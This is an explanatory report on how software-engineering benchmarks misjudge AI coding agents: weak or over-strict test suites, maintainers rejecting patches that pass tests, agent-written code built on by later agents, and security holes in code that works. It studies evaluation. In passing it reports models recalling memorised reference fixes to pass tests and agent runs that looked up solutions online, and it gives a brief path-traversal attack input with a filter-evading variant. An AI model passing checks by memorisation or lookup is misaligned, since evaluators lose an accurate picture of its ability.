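In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tried to strengthen the test suites. They had GPT-4o read the issue, the code and the existing tests, decide where a new test belonged, and write it. They ran each new test on the reference patch and on agents' patches that had passed the existing tests. If the results differed, two of the researchers reviewed the case by hand.

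They found 36 tasks with insufficient tests, 26 of them in SWE-bench Verified and 23 in SWE-bench Lite, a 300-task subset that overlaps with Verified. One task was to make a curve-fitting function in the plotting library Seaborn handle missing data. In the original test, the x and y values were missing from the same rows. A patch from an IBM agent dropped the missing values from x and y separately and raised an error if the two resulting lists differed in length. It passed the test but failed on any data with missing values in only one column.

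In all, they counted 345 patches that had wrongly passed, 176 on Lite and 169 on Verified. The new tests did not catch all of these. SWE-bench parses a log to determine which tests passed, and its parser often misread test names. In one Django task, for example, it treated the comment "Regression for #9362" as a test name. A corrected parser exposed 64 wrong patches on Lite and 79 on Verified, nearly half of the Verified total. The new tests had also caught some of these patches.

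Yu went much further with a different group in *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the ICML machine learning conference. They strengthened the suites in two stages. In the first, GPT-5 wrote new tests and revised any that seemed tied to the details of the reference patch. A program analysis then found the lines that the patch affected or depended on, and GPT-5 added tests for any of those lines that no test had run.

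The second stage used the idea behind the mutation score. GPT-5 wrote up to two deliberately wrong variants of the reference patch that still passed the original tests. Language models then decided, by three votes, whether each variant was relevant to the issue and whether it behaved differently from the reference. If a wrong variant passed the strengthened suite, GPT-5 wrote a test to reject it. If a variant behaved the same as the reference patch but failed, GPT-5 loosened the test that rejected it.

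Yu and colleagues ran the new suites on 11,041 patches by the top 30 agents, all of which had passed SWE-bench Verified. The suites rejected 2,184 of the patches (19.8%), including at least one for 251 of the 500 tasks. The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and the agent dropped to fifth place. The first tests requested from GPT-5 lowered scores by an average of 10.3 points. Adding tests for the missed lines increased the average drop to 11.3 points, and the second stage, which used the wrong variants, increased it to 14.6. Harder tasks did not have better tests. On a sample of 150 SWE-bench Pro tasks that at least one agent had solved, the method strengthened 65% of the suites and lowered scores by 16.5 points.

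Two researchers sorted 100 of the rejected patches by type of error. According to Yu and colleagues' conference slides, 46% had logic errors and 29% were incomplete fixes (an earlier version of the paper gave 47% and 35%). One logic error involved a button in Django's administration pages that saves a copy of a record. The button should appear for anyone allowed to add records, but it depended on permission to change them. The agent's patch required both permissions, and no original test tried a user who could add records but not change them. An incomplete fix in SymPy let programmers extend a class of permutations, but some operations still returned objects of the original class.

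The results also show that the value of a pass depends on the model's ability. The table covers three models using the same simple tools. The last two columns are calculated from their scores, assuming the strengthened suites are always right.

| Model | Original score | Score with added tests | Share of passing patches that are wrong | Share of wrong patches that passed ($f$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
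| GPT-4o | 23.2% | 16.8% | 28% | 8% |
| o3 | 58.4% | 43.8% | 25% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.4% | 58.0% | 22% | 39% |

The original tests rejected more than 90% of GPT-4o's wrong patches but only about 60% of those from Claude Opus 4.5. Passing patches from Opus, the stronger model, were still slightly more likely to be correct, because it made fewer mistakes. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* reported the same pattern for other tasks. The pattern suggests that a test suite that was adequate in 2024 may miss many of a later model's mistakes.

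The new suites are not always right. When Yu and colleagues inspected them by hand, they found tests on 53 of the 500 tasks that required some peculiarity of the reference patch. In pytest, a tool for running tests, a fix had to display certain values without crashing. The developers' patch cut the displayed text off at 42 characters, and a generated test required the same cutoff. Yu and colleagues corrected these tests before calculating the 19.8% figure. Without the 53 tasks, the suites reject 1,683 patches, or 15%.

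Some of the remaining rejections are also debatable. Django passes a database password to another program through an environment variable, which must be a string. The developers' patch converts the password to a string first. The new suite rejected 25 patches that did not, because they fail if someone has configured the password as a number. That is a real weakness, but a reviewer could reasonably say that users should configure the password as a string.

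This may partly explain why the estimates differ so much. Wang and colleagues put the share of wrong patches at 11% and left two thirds of their sample undecided, while a test suite passes or fails every patch. Yu and colleagues also studied later agents and searched harder for errors. On the same 11,041 patches, UTBoost's tests lowered scores by only 0.7 points on average.

### Correct patches rejected

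OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the opposite error. The best scores on SWE-bench Verified had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI investigated whether the slow progress was due to the models or the tasks. It selected the 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every problem they reported.

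The February audit found that 59.4% of these tasks had serious flaws in the tests or the description. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests enforced implementation details that the issue left open. In 18.8%, they checked for features that the description did not mention, and another 5.1% had various other flaws.

One of the over-strict suites belongs to a task from Pylint, which checks Python code for mistakes. A companion tool draws diagrams of a program's classes, and a user opened an issue asking for the diagrams to show the types that programmers declare in their code. The developers' fix added a helper function called `get_annotation`, which does not appear in the issue, and their tests import it by name. A patch that draws the diagrams correctly but has no function with that name fails at the import, before any test runs.

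A SymPy task shows how tests can require extra features. One pull request fixed three separate issues with a function that finds roots in modular arithmetic. The task description includes only one of them, but the tests cover all three. Models often fixed the described issue correctly and failed on the other two.

OpenAI chose the 138 tasks because o3 had trouble with them, so 59.4% is not an estimate for the whole benchmark. A task that rejects most correct patches would almost certainly end up in such a sample. About 82 tasks were flawed, or 16% of the 500, and the audit did not check the other 362.

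A model can also pass an over-strict test if it has memorized the original fix. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. The tests for one of these tasks required a new parameter, `edit_only`, which the issue did not clearly call for. The model's written reasoning shows that it recalled the parameter from around Django 4.1. Every frontier model OpenAI examined could reproduce the reference patch or exact details of the description for at least some tasks. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead.

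OpenAI withdrew that recommendation in July 2026. By then the best pass rate on Pro's public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. For OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter read the instructions, tests and models' attempts for all 731 tasks and flagged 286 that looked faulty. Those 286 then had two separate reviews. In the first, AI agents that could run the code investigated each task and a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the second, five software engineers judged each task and found 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI summarises the result as about 30%.

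Both percentages may be too low because they are calculated as if the 445 tasks that the filter passed over were all sound. They also include faults other than over-strict tests, namely descriptions that left out requirements or pointed towards the wrong behaviour, and tests that checked too little of the requested feature. Low coverage was the main fault in 4.1% of all tasks according to the agents' review, and in 9.4% according to the human reviewers.

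These last figures are much lower than the 65% of sampled Pro suites that Yu and colleagues strengthened, but the criteria were different. Yu and colleagues counted a suite as strengthened if a new test rejected even one patch that had passed, while OpenAI's reviewers looked for the main reason a task was broken. OpenAI's filter also used records of models' failures, which are better evidence that tests reject correct patches than that they accept wrong ones.

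A model that passes 80.3% of the tasks must be passing some of the broken ones. The broken tasks it passes make up at least 8% of the benchmark by the agents' count and at least 14% by the human reviewers' count. It can pass them because tests with low coverage are easy to pass, and because a model can sometimes guess an unstated requirement or have memorized it.

### Loosening the tests, and the trade-off

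Proving that a test is too strict is harder than proving that a suite is too weak. One wrong patch that passes exposes a weak suite, but a patch that fails may simply be wrong. Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, tried to detect over-strict tests automatically. They gave two language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, the task description and the tests, without the rest of the code or the reference patch. They asked each model whether the tests would accept every correct fix that competent developers who know the project and have read the description might reasonably write. A task counted as over-strict only if both models predicted that some correct fixes would fail.

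Aggarwal and Hu checked this method on 206 tasks they already had other evidence about. The models flagged 89% of the 112 tasks that human reviewers had found over-strict, and 4% of the 94 that seemed fine based on both human review and agents' results. Across the full benchmarks, the models flagged 23% of SWE-bench Verified tasks and 35% of public SWE-bench Pro tasks. On Verified, the top 30 agents solved an average of 31% of the flagged tasks and 88% of the others. The gap could also exist because the flagged tasks were harder, so Aggarwal and Hu checked the flags by changing the tests.

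They asked Claude Opus 5.5 to loosen the tests only where the description left the required behavior open. The revised tests still had to fail on the unfixed code and accept both the reference patch and the agents' patches that had passed before. Of 2,186 patches that had failed only the fail-to-pass tests on flagged tasks, 61% now passed. In one of these tasks, a Django form crashed when a user entered an enormous year. The original test required the form to return exactly "0-0-0" for such a date, although the issue didn't specify a return value.

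Loosening any test lets more patches through, so Aggarwal and Hu also had the model loosen tests on 79 tasks that neither judge had flagged. Of the patches that had failed the original tests, 29% passed the loosened ones. Most of these came from five tasks. In four of the five, the patches that Aggarwal and Hu inspected fixed the case in the issue but missed a related one, so the original tests had correctly rejected them.

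Another Pylint task shows the difficulty in a single suite. The issue was a request for Pylint to stop storing its data in its own folder and follow a standard that puts such data under `~/.local/share`. The original test required the folder for cached files instead, and all 30 top agents failed. The loosened test accepts any full path that names Pylint and avoids the old location. All 30 patches passed it, including one that used the exact folder in the issue. A patch that stored the data in `/tmp/pylint` would also pass, even though nobody had requested that location.

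Adding a test carries the reverse risk. It can remove a false acceptance and create a false rejection at the same time. Let $c$ again be the share of attempts that are correct and $f$ the chance that a wrong one passes, and let $r$ be the chance that a correct one fails. Among the accepted patches, the ratio of wrong to right is

$$\frac{(1-c)\,f}{c\,(1-r)}.$$

A new test improves this ratio only if it cuts $f$ by a larger proportion than it cuts $1-r$. Suppose 60 of 100 patches are correct, and a suite accepts all 60, along with 16 of the 40 wrong ones. Then 21% of the accepted patches are wrong. If a new test catches 2 more wrong patches but also rejects 12 correct ones over the wording of an error message, the suite is stricter, but the share of accepted patches that are wrong rises to 23%.

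Both kinds of error are large on SWE-bench Verified. When Yu and colleagues collected their data, the top-ranked agent, which combined ByteDance's TRAE with its Doubao model, had an official score of 78.8%. The added tests in SWE-ABS reduce that to 62.2%. Aggarwal and Hu's correction would raise the official score to 87.8% if every patch that passed a loosened test counted as a success. They call their gains an upper bound because some of those patches may be wrong in ways the loosened tests no longer check. Nobody has yet applied both corrections together, so the agent's true score could lie well inside this 26-point range.

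A third possible repair is to keep the test unchanged and add the missing requirement to the description, which Aggarwal and Hu suggest as future work. SWE-bench Pro already does some of this by including lists of requirements and the names that the new code must use with its descriptions, but the two judges still flagged more than a third of its tasks.

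## Maintainers' verdicts on patches that passed the tests

Each reference patch in SWE-bench passed the tests, and a maintainer of the project also read it and agreed to merge it. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, asked maintainers to review agents' patches in much the same way and published the results in March 2026 as *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main*. (A PR is a pull request, and "main" is the official version of a project's code.) The maintainers rejected more than half of the agents' passing patches, but they also rejected about a third of the human patches that their projects had merged.

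### How the maintainers reviewed the patches

METR recruited four active maintainers: two from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one from the documentation generator Sphinx, and one from pytest. They reviewed 296 patches that five models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5) wrote for 95 issues from SWE-bench Verified. The counts for each model add up to 265 passing patches, and the other 31 are apparently failing ones that maintainers saw in a pilot and a later check. The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the reference patches.

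The maintainers reviewed the patches on GitHub, in private copies of each project as it stood at the time of the issue. They were not told who or what had written each patch. They either accepted it or requested changes, gave a reason, and estimated how close it was to being mergeable. They were told to ignore missing tests, because the agents had not been pushed to write proper ones. This made the review more lenient than a real one.

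### Adjusting for strict or inconsistent reviewers

The maintainers accepted about 68% of the human patches. They rated 85% of all the human patches as at least 80% of the way to mergeable, so many of the rejections probably concerned details on which reviewers differ. To allow for this, METR divided every acceptance rate by 68%. If maintainers would accept a model's patches for 34% of the issues, the model's adjusted score is 0.34/0.68 = 50%. The automatic scores need no adjustment, because all the human patches pass the tests.

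On average, the automatic score was 24.2 percentage points above the adjusted acceptance rate (with a standard error of 2.7) and 34.9 points above the raw one. These two gaps are enough to work out the averages themselves. If $a$ is the automatic score and $m$ the raw acceptance rate, then

$$a - m = 34.9, \qquad a - \frac{m}{0.68} = 24.2,$$

which gives $m \approx 22.7$ and $a \approx 57.6$.

| Average over the five models | Raw | Adjusted |
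|---|---|---|
| Issues with a patch that passes the tests | 57.6% | 57.6% |
| Issues with a patch that maintainers would merge | 22.7% | 33.4% |
| Gap | 34.9 points | 24.2 points |

By this calculation, maintainers rejected about 61% of the passing patches, or 42% after the adjustment. METR summarises the adjusted result as roughly half.

The division is exactly right if maintainers accept 68% of the patches that deserve merging and none of the others. If they also accept some bad patches, the adjusted score is too high. It is too low if they accepted some of the human patches because they recognised them, as those patches have been part of their projects for years. The 68% comes from only 47 patches, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 55% to 80%. Over that range, the average gap varies from about 16 to 29 points, which is large even at the low end.

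Another assumption is that maintainers would have rejected every patch that failed the tests. The 31 failing patches covered 27 issues, and the tests had wrongly rejected a valid patch for only one of those issues. But the 31 patches were not a random sample, and Aggarwal and Hu flagged the tests on 23% of SWE-bench Verified tasks as too strict. If maintainers would have merged many of the failing patches, the models' scores should be higher and the gap smaller. That would not change the share of passing patches that maintainers rejected.

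The evidence that the gap is growing is much weaker, and five models are too few to settle the question. The automatic score rose 9.6 points a year faster than the adjusted acceptance rate, with a standard error of 5.5. Without GPT-5, which was not the best model on the benchmark when it came out, the difference falls to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. The gap narrowed over time in scikit-learn but widened in Sphinx and pytest.

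### Functional errors and poor quality

A maintainer could reject a patch because it did not fix the issue, because it broke other code, or because the code was poor, for example verbose or inconsistent with the project's conventions. If the maintainer was right about either of the first two, which are functional errors, the patch was a false acceptance of the kind that Wang and colleagues and Yu and colleagues counted. Another test could in principle have caught such an error, but a patch with poor code may behave correctly on every input.

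Maintainers accepted many more patches from Claude 3.7 Sonnet than from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but they also found more passing patches that did not fix the issue. Claude Opus 4's acceptance rate was barely higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, but many of its patches passed the tests with poor code where Claude 3.7 Sonnet's had failed them. That is still progress, since working code that needs tidying is usually closer to useful than code that doesn't work. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly in code quality, where GPT-5 was well behind the Anthropic models.

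Some of the maintainers' verdicts on functionality may be wrong. They had no continuous integration, which automatically runs a project's tests and style checks on each proposed change, so they relied largely on reading the code. The earlier disputes over SWE-bench patches show how easily a reader can misjudge whether two pieces of code do the same thing.

METR's *Research Update* (2025), an earlier and much smaller study, separated the kinds of fault in more detail. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 issues from two large projects, the JavaScript library stdlib and the Python testing library Hypothesis. The issues had taken human maintainers an average of 1.3 hours each. The agent passed the developers' hidden tests in 38% of its attempts. METR staff then reviewed 15 of its patches and found none that a maintainer could merge without further work.

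Only four of those 15 patches had passed the tests. One of the four had an error in its core functionality. All four lacked adequate tests, three lacked required documentation, three had formatting or similar problems, and two had other quality problems. These faults were about as common among the 11 patches that had failed, so knowing that a patch had passed was little help in predicting whether it had them. The reviewers guessed that a passing patch would take another 26 minutes to fix on average.

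The two results are not directly comparable. The human patches in the first study changed more than 500 lines on average, compared with about 17 in the second. The first study also counted missing tests as a fault.

Neither study shows that agents are unable to write mergeable code. In both, the agent had one attempt and never saw a reviewer's comments, whereas human developers usually revise a pull request before anyone merges it. METR expects better instructions would remove many of the quality problems. It also notes that its later study used old issues from one benchmark and a single agent program, and included no model newer than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025.

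### Later models

No one appears to have repeated the experiment with newer models. A blog post, *Are LLMs not getting better?*, used the maintainers' verdicts to argue that models had not improved at programming for over a year, but acknowledged in a postscript that nobody had measured merge rates as carefully for anything after Sonnet 4.5. Five data points are too few to support this conclusion, particularly as they come from a mix of larger and smaller models from two companies.

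*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes the nearest successor, a benchmark built at Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin. More than 20 maintainers wrote 150 tasks for 36 open-source projects and set out what they would require before merging a solution. A patch that fails any requirement marked as a blocker scores zero. Any other patch is scored by the weighted share of all the requirements it meets. The best model in June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 51.8% on all the tasks and 13.4% on the 50 hardest.

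These scores can't extend METR's trend line, since the tasks are harder and a score is not an acceptance rate. But they suggest that maintainers' requirements were still difficult for a much later model. Cognition has a commercial interest in coding agents, and has since revised the benchmark. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, version 1.1 gives zero to any run that unfairly looked up a solution online, and the public leaderboard now uses version 2.0.

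One of the tasks asks for a function, `LOG_WARNING()`, that prints every warning to the standard error stream. Claude Opus 4.8 repeatedly used it for the first line of a long warning and wrote the remaining lines directly to the stream. The output is exactly what the maintainer wanted, so no test of the program's present behaviour could distinguish this code from code that prints the whole warning through `LOG_WARNING()`. But if someone later changes the function to write to a file, only the first line of each long warning will go there. The maintainer would not accept a patch unless it printed the whole warning through the function.

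FrontierCode automates much of the review. It limits which files a patch may touch and how much it may add. It runs the agent's tests on the old code, where they must fail to show that they detect the problem. A language model judges style and design against the maintainer's written criteria. Checks like these can bring a score closer to a maintainer's intent, but the maintainers spent over 40 hours on each task.

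In *Do Newer Models Produce Better Patches?*, Sun, Ståhl and colleagues (2026) used automatic tools to compare patches from Claude Opus 4.6 and the older Claude Sonnet 4, and from DeepSeek V3.2 and the older DeepSeek R1. The newer models solved more of the 300 tasks in SWE-bench Lite (133 against 108 for Claude, and 133 against 79 for DeepSeek). On tasks that both models in a pair had solved, two programs that scan code for faults found no significant difference in quality, and the newer models' patches were not consistently faster. Most of the differences in one scanner's findings were zero. Either the patches were equally good or the scanner doesn't detect the problems a maintainer would object to in a short patch.

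Quality also depends on the agent. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) compared pull requests from five agents. The typical Claude Code pull request, for example, had more deeply nested code than those from the other agents, while the typical one from Codex or Devin added no comments. The typical human pull request also added none, so the number of comments is a poor guide to what maintainers want.

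### Whether later work suffers

Maintainers care about structure because somebody will have to change the code again. METR raised the possibility that maintainers' standards will matter less once agents make those changes. Two research groups have tested whether agents have more difficulty building on code written by agents than on code written by people.

In *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026) turned tasks from SWE-bench and similar benchmarks into two-step tasks. They deleted the bodies of the functions that the original fix would change and had an agent write new ones. They kept the agent's version only if it passed the tests of existing behaviour and had not already fixed the issue. The same model then tried to fix the issue, once starting from its own version and once from the developers'.

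Across four models and four benchmarks, agents did worse starting from agent-written code than from human-written code in 12 of 16 comparisons, by up to 13.1 percentage points. The differences for single models are noisy because each attempt ran only once. In 454 cases, the agent succeeded from only one of the two starting points, and in 64% of those it was the human-written code.

When the agent's first version checked inputs or handled errors differently from the developers' code, the odds that only the developers' code would lead to success were 1.83 times as high. For instance, where the developers' code raised an error for a missing attribute, an agent's might quietly return an empty value. The existing tests had accepted both. Standard measures of complexity and length in the agent's version did not predict which starting point would do better. A model that examined the failures could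 trace only about a fifth of them to differences in input checks or error handling, so most of the gap remains unexplained.

Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, ran a longer version of the experiment with newer models. They reconstructed the histories of 140 open-source Python projects as 280 chains of 20 requests, with hidden tests for each request. To compare the developers' code with the agent's as a starting point, they built two versions of a project up to the same point. One used the developers' code for all the earlier requests, and the other used code from the agent, which had retried each request until its hidden tests passed. The agent then attempted the next request eight times from each version.

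| Model | Success on developers' code | Success on its own code | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 96.5% | 95.9% | −0.6 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 94.8% | 91.2% | −3.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.6% | 91.3% | −3.3 |
| GLM-5.2 | 92.2% | 89.6% | −2.6 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 93.2% | 94.0% | +0.8 |

Across 11 models, the difference ranged from −3.6 to +0.8 points and averaged about −1. It was statistically distinguishable from zero only for Opus 5, Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2.

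Cuadron and Gupta also checked whether access to the tests was helping the agents' code. In the first run, both versions of the project included the developers' tests for the completed requests, which the agent could read and run. In the second run, which produced the figures above, neither version included them. The tests for the next request were hidden in both runs. Visible tests raised success by 4 to 5 points on either version for GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5, the two models with clean data in both runs. The tests showed the agents when they had broken something and which names and conventions later requests relied on. But the difference in success between the two versions changed little, by between −0.4 and +1.5 points across the four models in the comparison, and every confidence interval included zero.

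The experiment had limited power to detect bad structure. The typical project had only about 400 lines of code when its first chain began, and the agents succeeded so often that there was little room for a difference. The comparison also included only cases where the agent had completed every earlier request, and for each model between 9 and 22 of the 140 projects supplied no data. Those projects were presumably harder, and structure might have mattered more in them. Patel and colleagues used larger projects and older models, either of which could explain their larger gap.

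Undetected functional errors did far more harm than authorship. Cuadron and Gupta also let ten agents work through the chains alone, without telling them whether the hidden tests had passed. On average, the agents finished only 51% of chains with all the tests passing at the end. After a request had failed unnoticed, the next one was on average 18 percentage points more likely to fail. Some of that increase arose because difficult requests tend to come together, but the same requests failed 9 to 19 points less often when the agents started from the developers' code. When Cuadron and Gupta told the agents after each failed request only that verification had failed, and gave them one chance to repair the work, the share of completed chains rose to 59%.

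Agents were poor substitutes for a reviewer. When the ten models judged finished implementations, seven accepted 77–95% of the wrong ones. The other three, all from OpenAI, were stricter but rejected 41–58% of the correct ones. The agents' own tests barely lowered the chance of an undetected mistake.

Both experiments measure how hard it is to build on agents' code by whether the next set of tests passes, not by how long a person would need to understand that code. One controlled experiment with human developers, *Echoes of AI* (2026), found no penalty when they extended code that people had written with AI assistance, according to a summary by other researchers. That code had a human author involved throughout, unlike the patches METR's maintainers read.

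### Reverts at a company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a medium-sized software firm whose chief technology officer told staff in June 2025 to double their output with AI. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, by which time the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored.

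Over the same period, reverts (pull requests that undo an earlier change) fell slightly as a share of the total, even though people were reading less of the code. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed dropped from 89% to 68%, and the share that a human reviewer commented on dropped from 39% to 21%. If the agents had produced code that constantly broke the product, reverts should have risen. He and colleagues take the result as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, which seems right.

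It doesn't conflict with the maintainers' verdicts. The company's developers could correct an agent's work before submitting it and again after review, while METR's maintainers saw a first attempt. A company may also be willing to merge code that scikit-learn would send back.

A revert happens only if somebody notices a problem, traces it to a change, and decides that undoing the change is better than repairing it. Crashes and broken features often meet these conditions within days. A wrong result on a rare input may go unnoticed for months, and by then other code may depend on the change, so the developers will write a fix instead. Developers are unlikely to revert a function merely because it is long or duplicates another one. Such code slows down later changes, which a count of reverts does not measure.

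Growth also distorts the measure. The company's total volume of pull requests tripled, or grew about 9% a month. At that rate, if 2% of changes eventually needed reverting and this took six months, reverts would be only 1.2% of the pull requests in the month they appear, and a true rise from 2% to 3.4% would look like no change. Most reverts probably come much sooner, so the real distortion is likely smaller.

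He and colleagues also looked at follow-up repairs. In the two weeks after an AI-authored change, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than to open a new feature. But they could not see which files the fixes touched, so they could not tell whether a fix repaired the earlier change. Their estimates imply that over the whole period, bug fixes per developer grew 2.6-fold while all pull requests grew 1.8-fold. Without the company's issue tracker, they could not determine whether the extra fixes cleared a backlog of old faults or repaired new ones that the agents introduced.

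## Working code with security holes

A security hole may remain in code for years. The feature works for everyone who uses it as intended, so users have nothing to report until an attacker finds the hole. Ordinary tests miss it because they also use the feature as intended.

### A requirement about every input

Take the earlier example of a function that returns files from a public folder. Suppose an agent writes it for a website, in two lines of Python:

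```python
def download(name):
    return open("/srv/public/" + name, "rb").read()
```

The suite has two tests. One checks that `download("terms.pdf")` returns the right file, and the other that asking for a missing file raises an error. The function passes both, and the tests execute every line of it. But `..` in a file path means the folder above, so `download("../../etc/passwd")` returns the server's list of user accounts. Security engineers call this flaw path traversal.

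Let $P(x)$ be the program's result on input $x$, and let $F$ be the set of forbidden results, such as the contents of any file outside the public folder. A suite of $K$ functional tests checks that

$$P(x_k) = y_k \quad \text{for } k = 1, \dots, K,$$

while the security requirement is that

$$P(x) \notin F \quad \text{for every } x \text{ an attacker could send.}$$

The requester rarely writes this requirement down. Someone who asks for a download function thinks about the files visitors should get and overlooks the files that should stay private.

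A test for a known attack doesn't rule out variants of it. Suppose the tester adds a test that `../../etc/passwd` must raise an error, and the agent responds by deleting every `../` from the name. The new test passes, but an attacker can then ask for `....//....//etc/passwd`, which the deletions turn into `../../etc/passwd`. The leap-year rule with 1000 in it had the same flaw, since it passed its tests but failed for the year 2400. The difference here is that an attacker searches for the input that fails. A sound fix works out which file the complete path leads to and refuses anything outside the folder. This covers every spelling of the path, but a reader has to learn that from the code because the test results don't show it.

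### Building separate tests for function and security

*Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, ICML, 2026) measured how often agents' working code has security holes. Vibe coding means building software by describing it to an AI agent, with little review of the code. The paper's benchmark, SusVibes, has 186 feature requests from 100 open-source Python projects. For each request, a human developer had committed a vulnerable version of the feature, and the project later fixed the vulnerability.

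Zhao and colleagues started from about 20,000 records of vulnerability fixes. Around 2,000 of these were in Python projects, and about 450 involved a recent enough version of Python and changed the project's tests. For each of these fixes, they took the vulnerable code from just before the fix. One agent deleted the feature. Another wrote a request for it in the style of a GitHub issue and was told not to mention security. A third checked that the request justified every line of the developers' corrected version. If some line went beyond the request, they deleted a larger piece of code and wrote a new request. Without this step, the security tests might have checked for something that wasn't part of the feature.

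The functional tests are the ones that went with the feature before the fix, and the security tests are the ones that the developers added with the fix. A task has 67 functional tests and 3.5 security tests on average. Zhao and colleagues kept a task only if three versions of the project gave these results:

| Version of the project | Functional tests | Security tests |
|---|---|---|
| Feature deleted | fail | fail |
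| Original feature, with the flaw | pass | fail |
| Feature after the developers' fix | pass | pass |

Two hundred tasks met this condition. Tests that developers write alongside a fix can be too strict, as SWE-bench's often are, so five software engineering experts reviewed the security tests. They judged that 6.5% of the tests depended on the developers' implementation and that another 44% might reject some unusual but secure solution. They then revised those tests, and 186 tasks remained after a second check.

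SecureAgentBench (2025) also turns old vulnerability fixes into tasks for agents and checks whether the agents' code works and is secure. According to Zhao and colleagues, it has smaller reference changes than SusVibes (42.5 lines on average, against 175) and covers fewer types of weakness (11, against 79).

### Four in five working solutions were vulnerable

Zhao and colleagues ran four models in each of three agent programs. The agents could run and revise their code, and all received a general reminder to follow good security practice. The table shows the results for SWE-agent. Its last column is calculated from the other two.

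| Model in SWE-agent | Passed functional tests | Passed both sets | Working solutions that failed on security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 57.0% | 11.8% | 79% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37.1% | 12.9% | 65% |
| Kimi K2 | 21.5% | 5.4% | 75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 18.3% | 6.5% | 64% |

Claude 4 Sonnet in SWE-agent wrote the most working solutions, but 79.3% of them were vulnerable. On average across all 12 combinations, about 35% of solutions worked and 8% were also secure. These figures are from the final conference version, and an earlier preprint has slightly different ones.

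If we count only solutions that passed both sets of tests as right, the functional suites accepted about half of Claude's wrong solutions (45.2 out of every 88.2, so $f$ is 51%). The original SWE-bench Verified tests accepted 39% of the wrong patches from Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger model. A high figure is expected here, because Zhao and colleagues kept a task only if its functional tests had already accepted the human version of the flaw.

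Some of the vulnerable solutions gave the right answer on every input. In one task, an agent had to write Django's function for checking a login password against the stored one. Some accounts have no usable password, and for these the secure version performs a dummy check so that the reply takes about as long as usual. The agent's version correctly returned "no", but it did so immediately, so an attacker who times the replies can learn which usernames exist. A test that compares return values can't detect this difference.

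Others were wrong on inputs that the functional tests evidently didn't include. In Wagtail, a system for managing websites, an agent wrote the function that turns an editor's link into HTML. The function accepted any address, including one that begins with `javascript:` and runs an attacker's code in the browser of an administrator who clicks it. In a library for login sessions, the agent's code read each session's creation time and maximum age but never compared them, so a stolen login cookie would never expire. Expiry is an ordinary feature as well as a security measure, and one functional test with an old cookie would have exposed the mistake.

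### Hints and reviews

Zhao and colleagues tried to reduce security holes by telling the agent, Claude 4 Sonnet in SWE-agent, what to watch for. In one condition, they gave it a list of all the weakness types in the benchmark, and it chose those relevant to its task and wrote the code with them in mind. In the other, they told it which type of weakness the task's security tests were about.

| Instructions | Passed functional tests | Passed both sets |
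|---|---|---|
| General reminder | 57.0% | 11.8% |
| Agent picks the likely weaknesses | 50.0% | 14.5% |
| Agent gets the actual weakness | 55.4% | 15.1% |

The correct hint raised security by 3.3 points, or about six tasks out of 186, and lowered functionality by 1.6 points. Letting the agent choose raised security by 2.7 points and lowered functionality by 7. Zhao and colleagues suggest that agents became more alert to attacks but neglected some of the functional requirements. Differences of a few tasks could partly be chance. More than 70% of the working solutions were vulnerable even when the agent knew which kind of mistake to avoid. An agent can know that a task involves, say, an information leak and still not recognize that its early `return` causes the leak.

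Ilya Kabanov tried stronger measures on newer models in a study published in July 2026. The security company Checkmarx paid for the study, but its page presenting the work, *The Weather Report*, states that Kabanov's research organisation kept control of the design and conclusions. *AI coding models make working code, not secure code* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that Kabanov reran SusVibes and an older benchmark of code snippets on Gemini 3.5 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. A general security reminder added between 1 and 8 points on the SusVibes tasks. Asking for more reasoning did not improve security and halved the number of working solutions.

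More structured steps worked better. When the model first had to write a threat model (an account of who might attack the feature and how), 43–49% of solutions were both working and secure. A security review of the finished code raised this to 47–56%, but took four to five times as much computing. In several cases, a model named the exact defence needed in its plan, then wrote code without it. So at least some of the holes don't come from ignorance, which may be why reviewing finished code helps when a hint beforehand does little.

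### Newer models write more secure code and more vulnerable code

Without these extra steps, the four newer models produced working code on 83–95% of tasks, compared with 44–61% for an earlier generation. Lagonsin reports that 24–36% of all the newer models' answers both worked and were secure, while Checkmarx gives the same range as the share of working code that was secure. On Checkmarx's reading, the share of all answers would be somewhere between 20% and 34%, but on either reading most of the working code was vulnerable.

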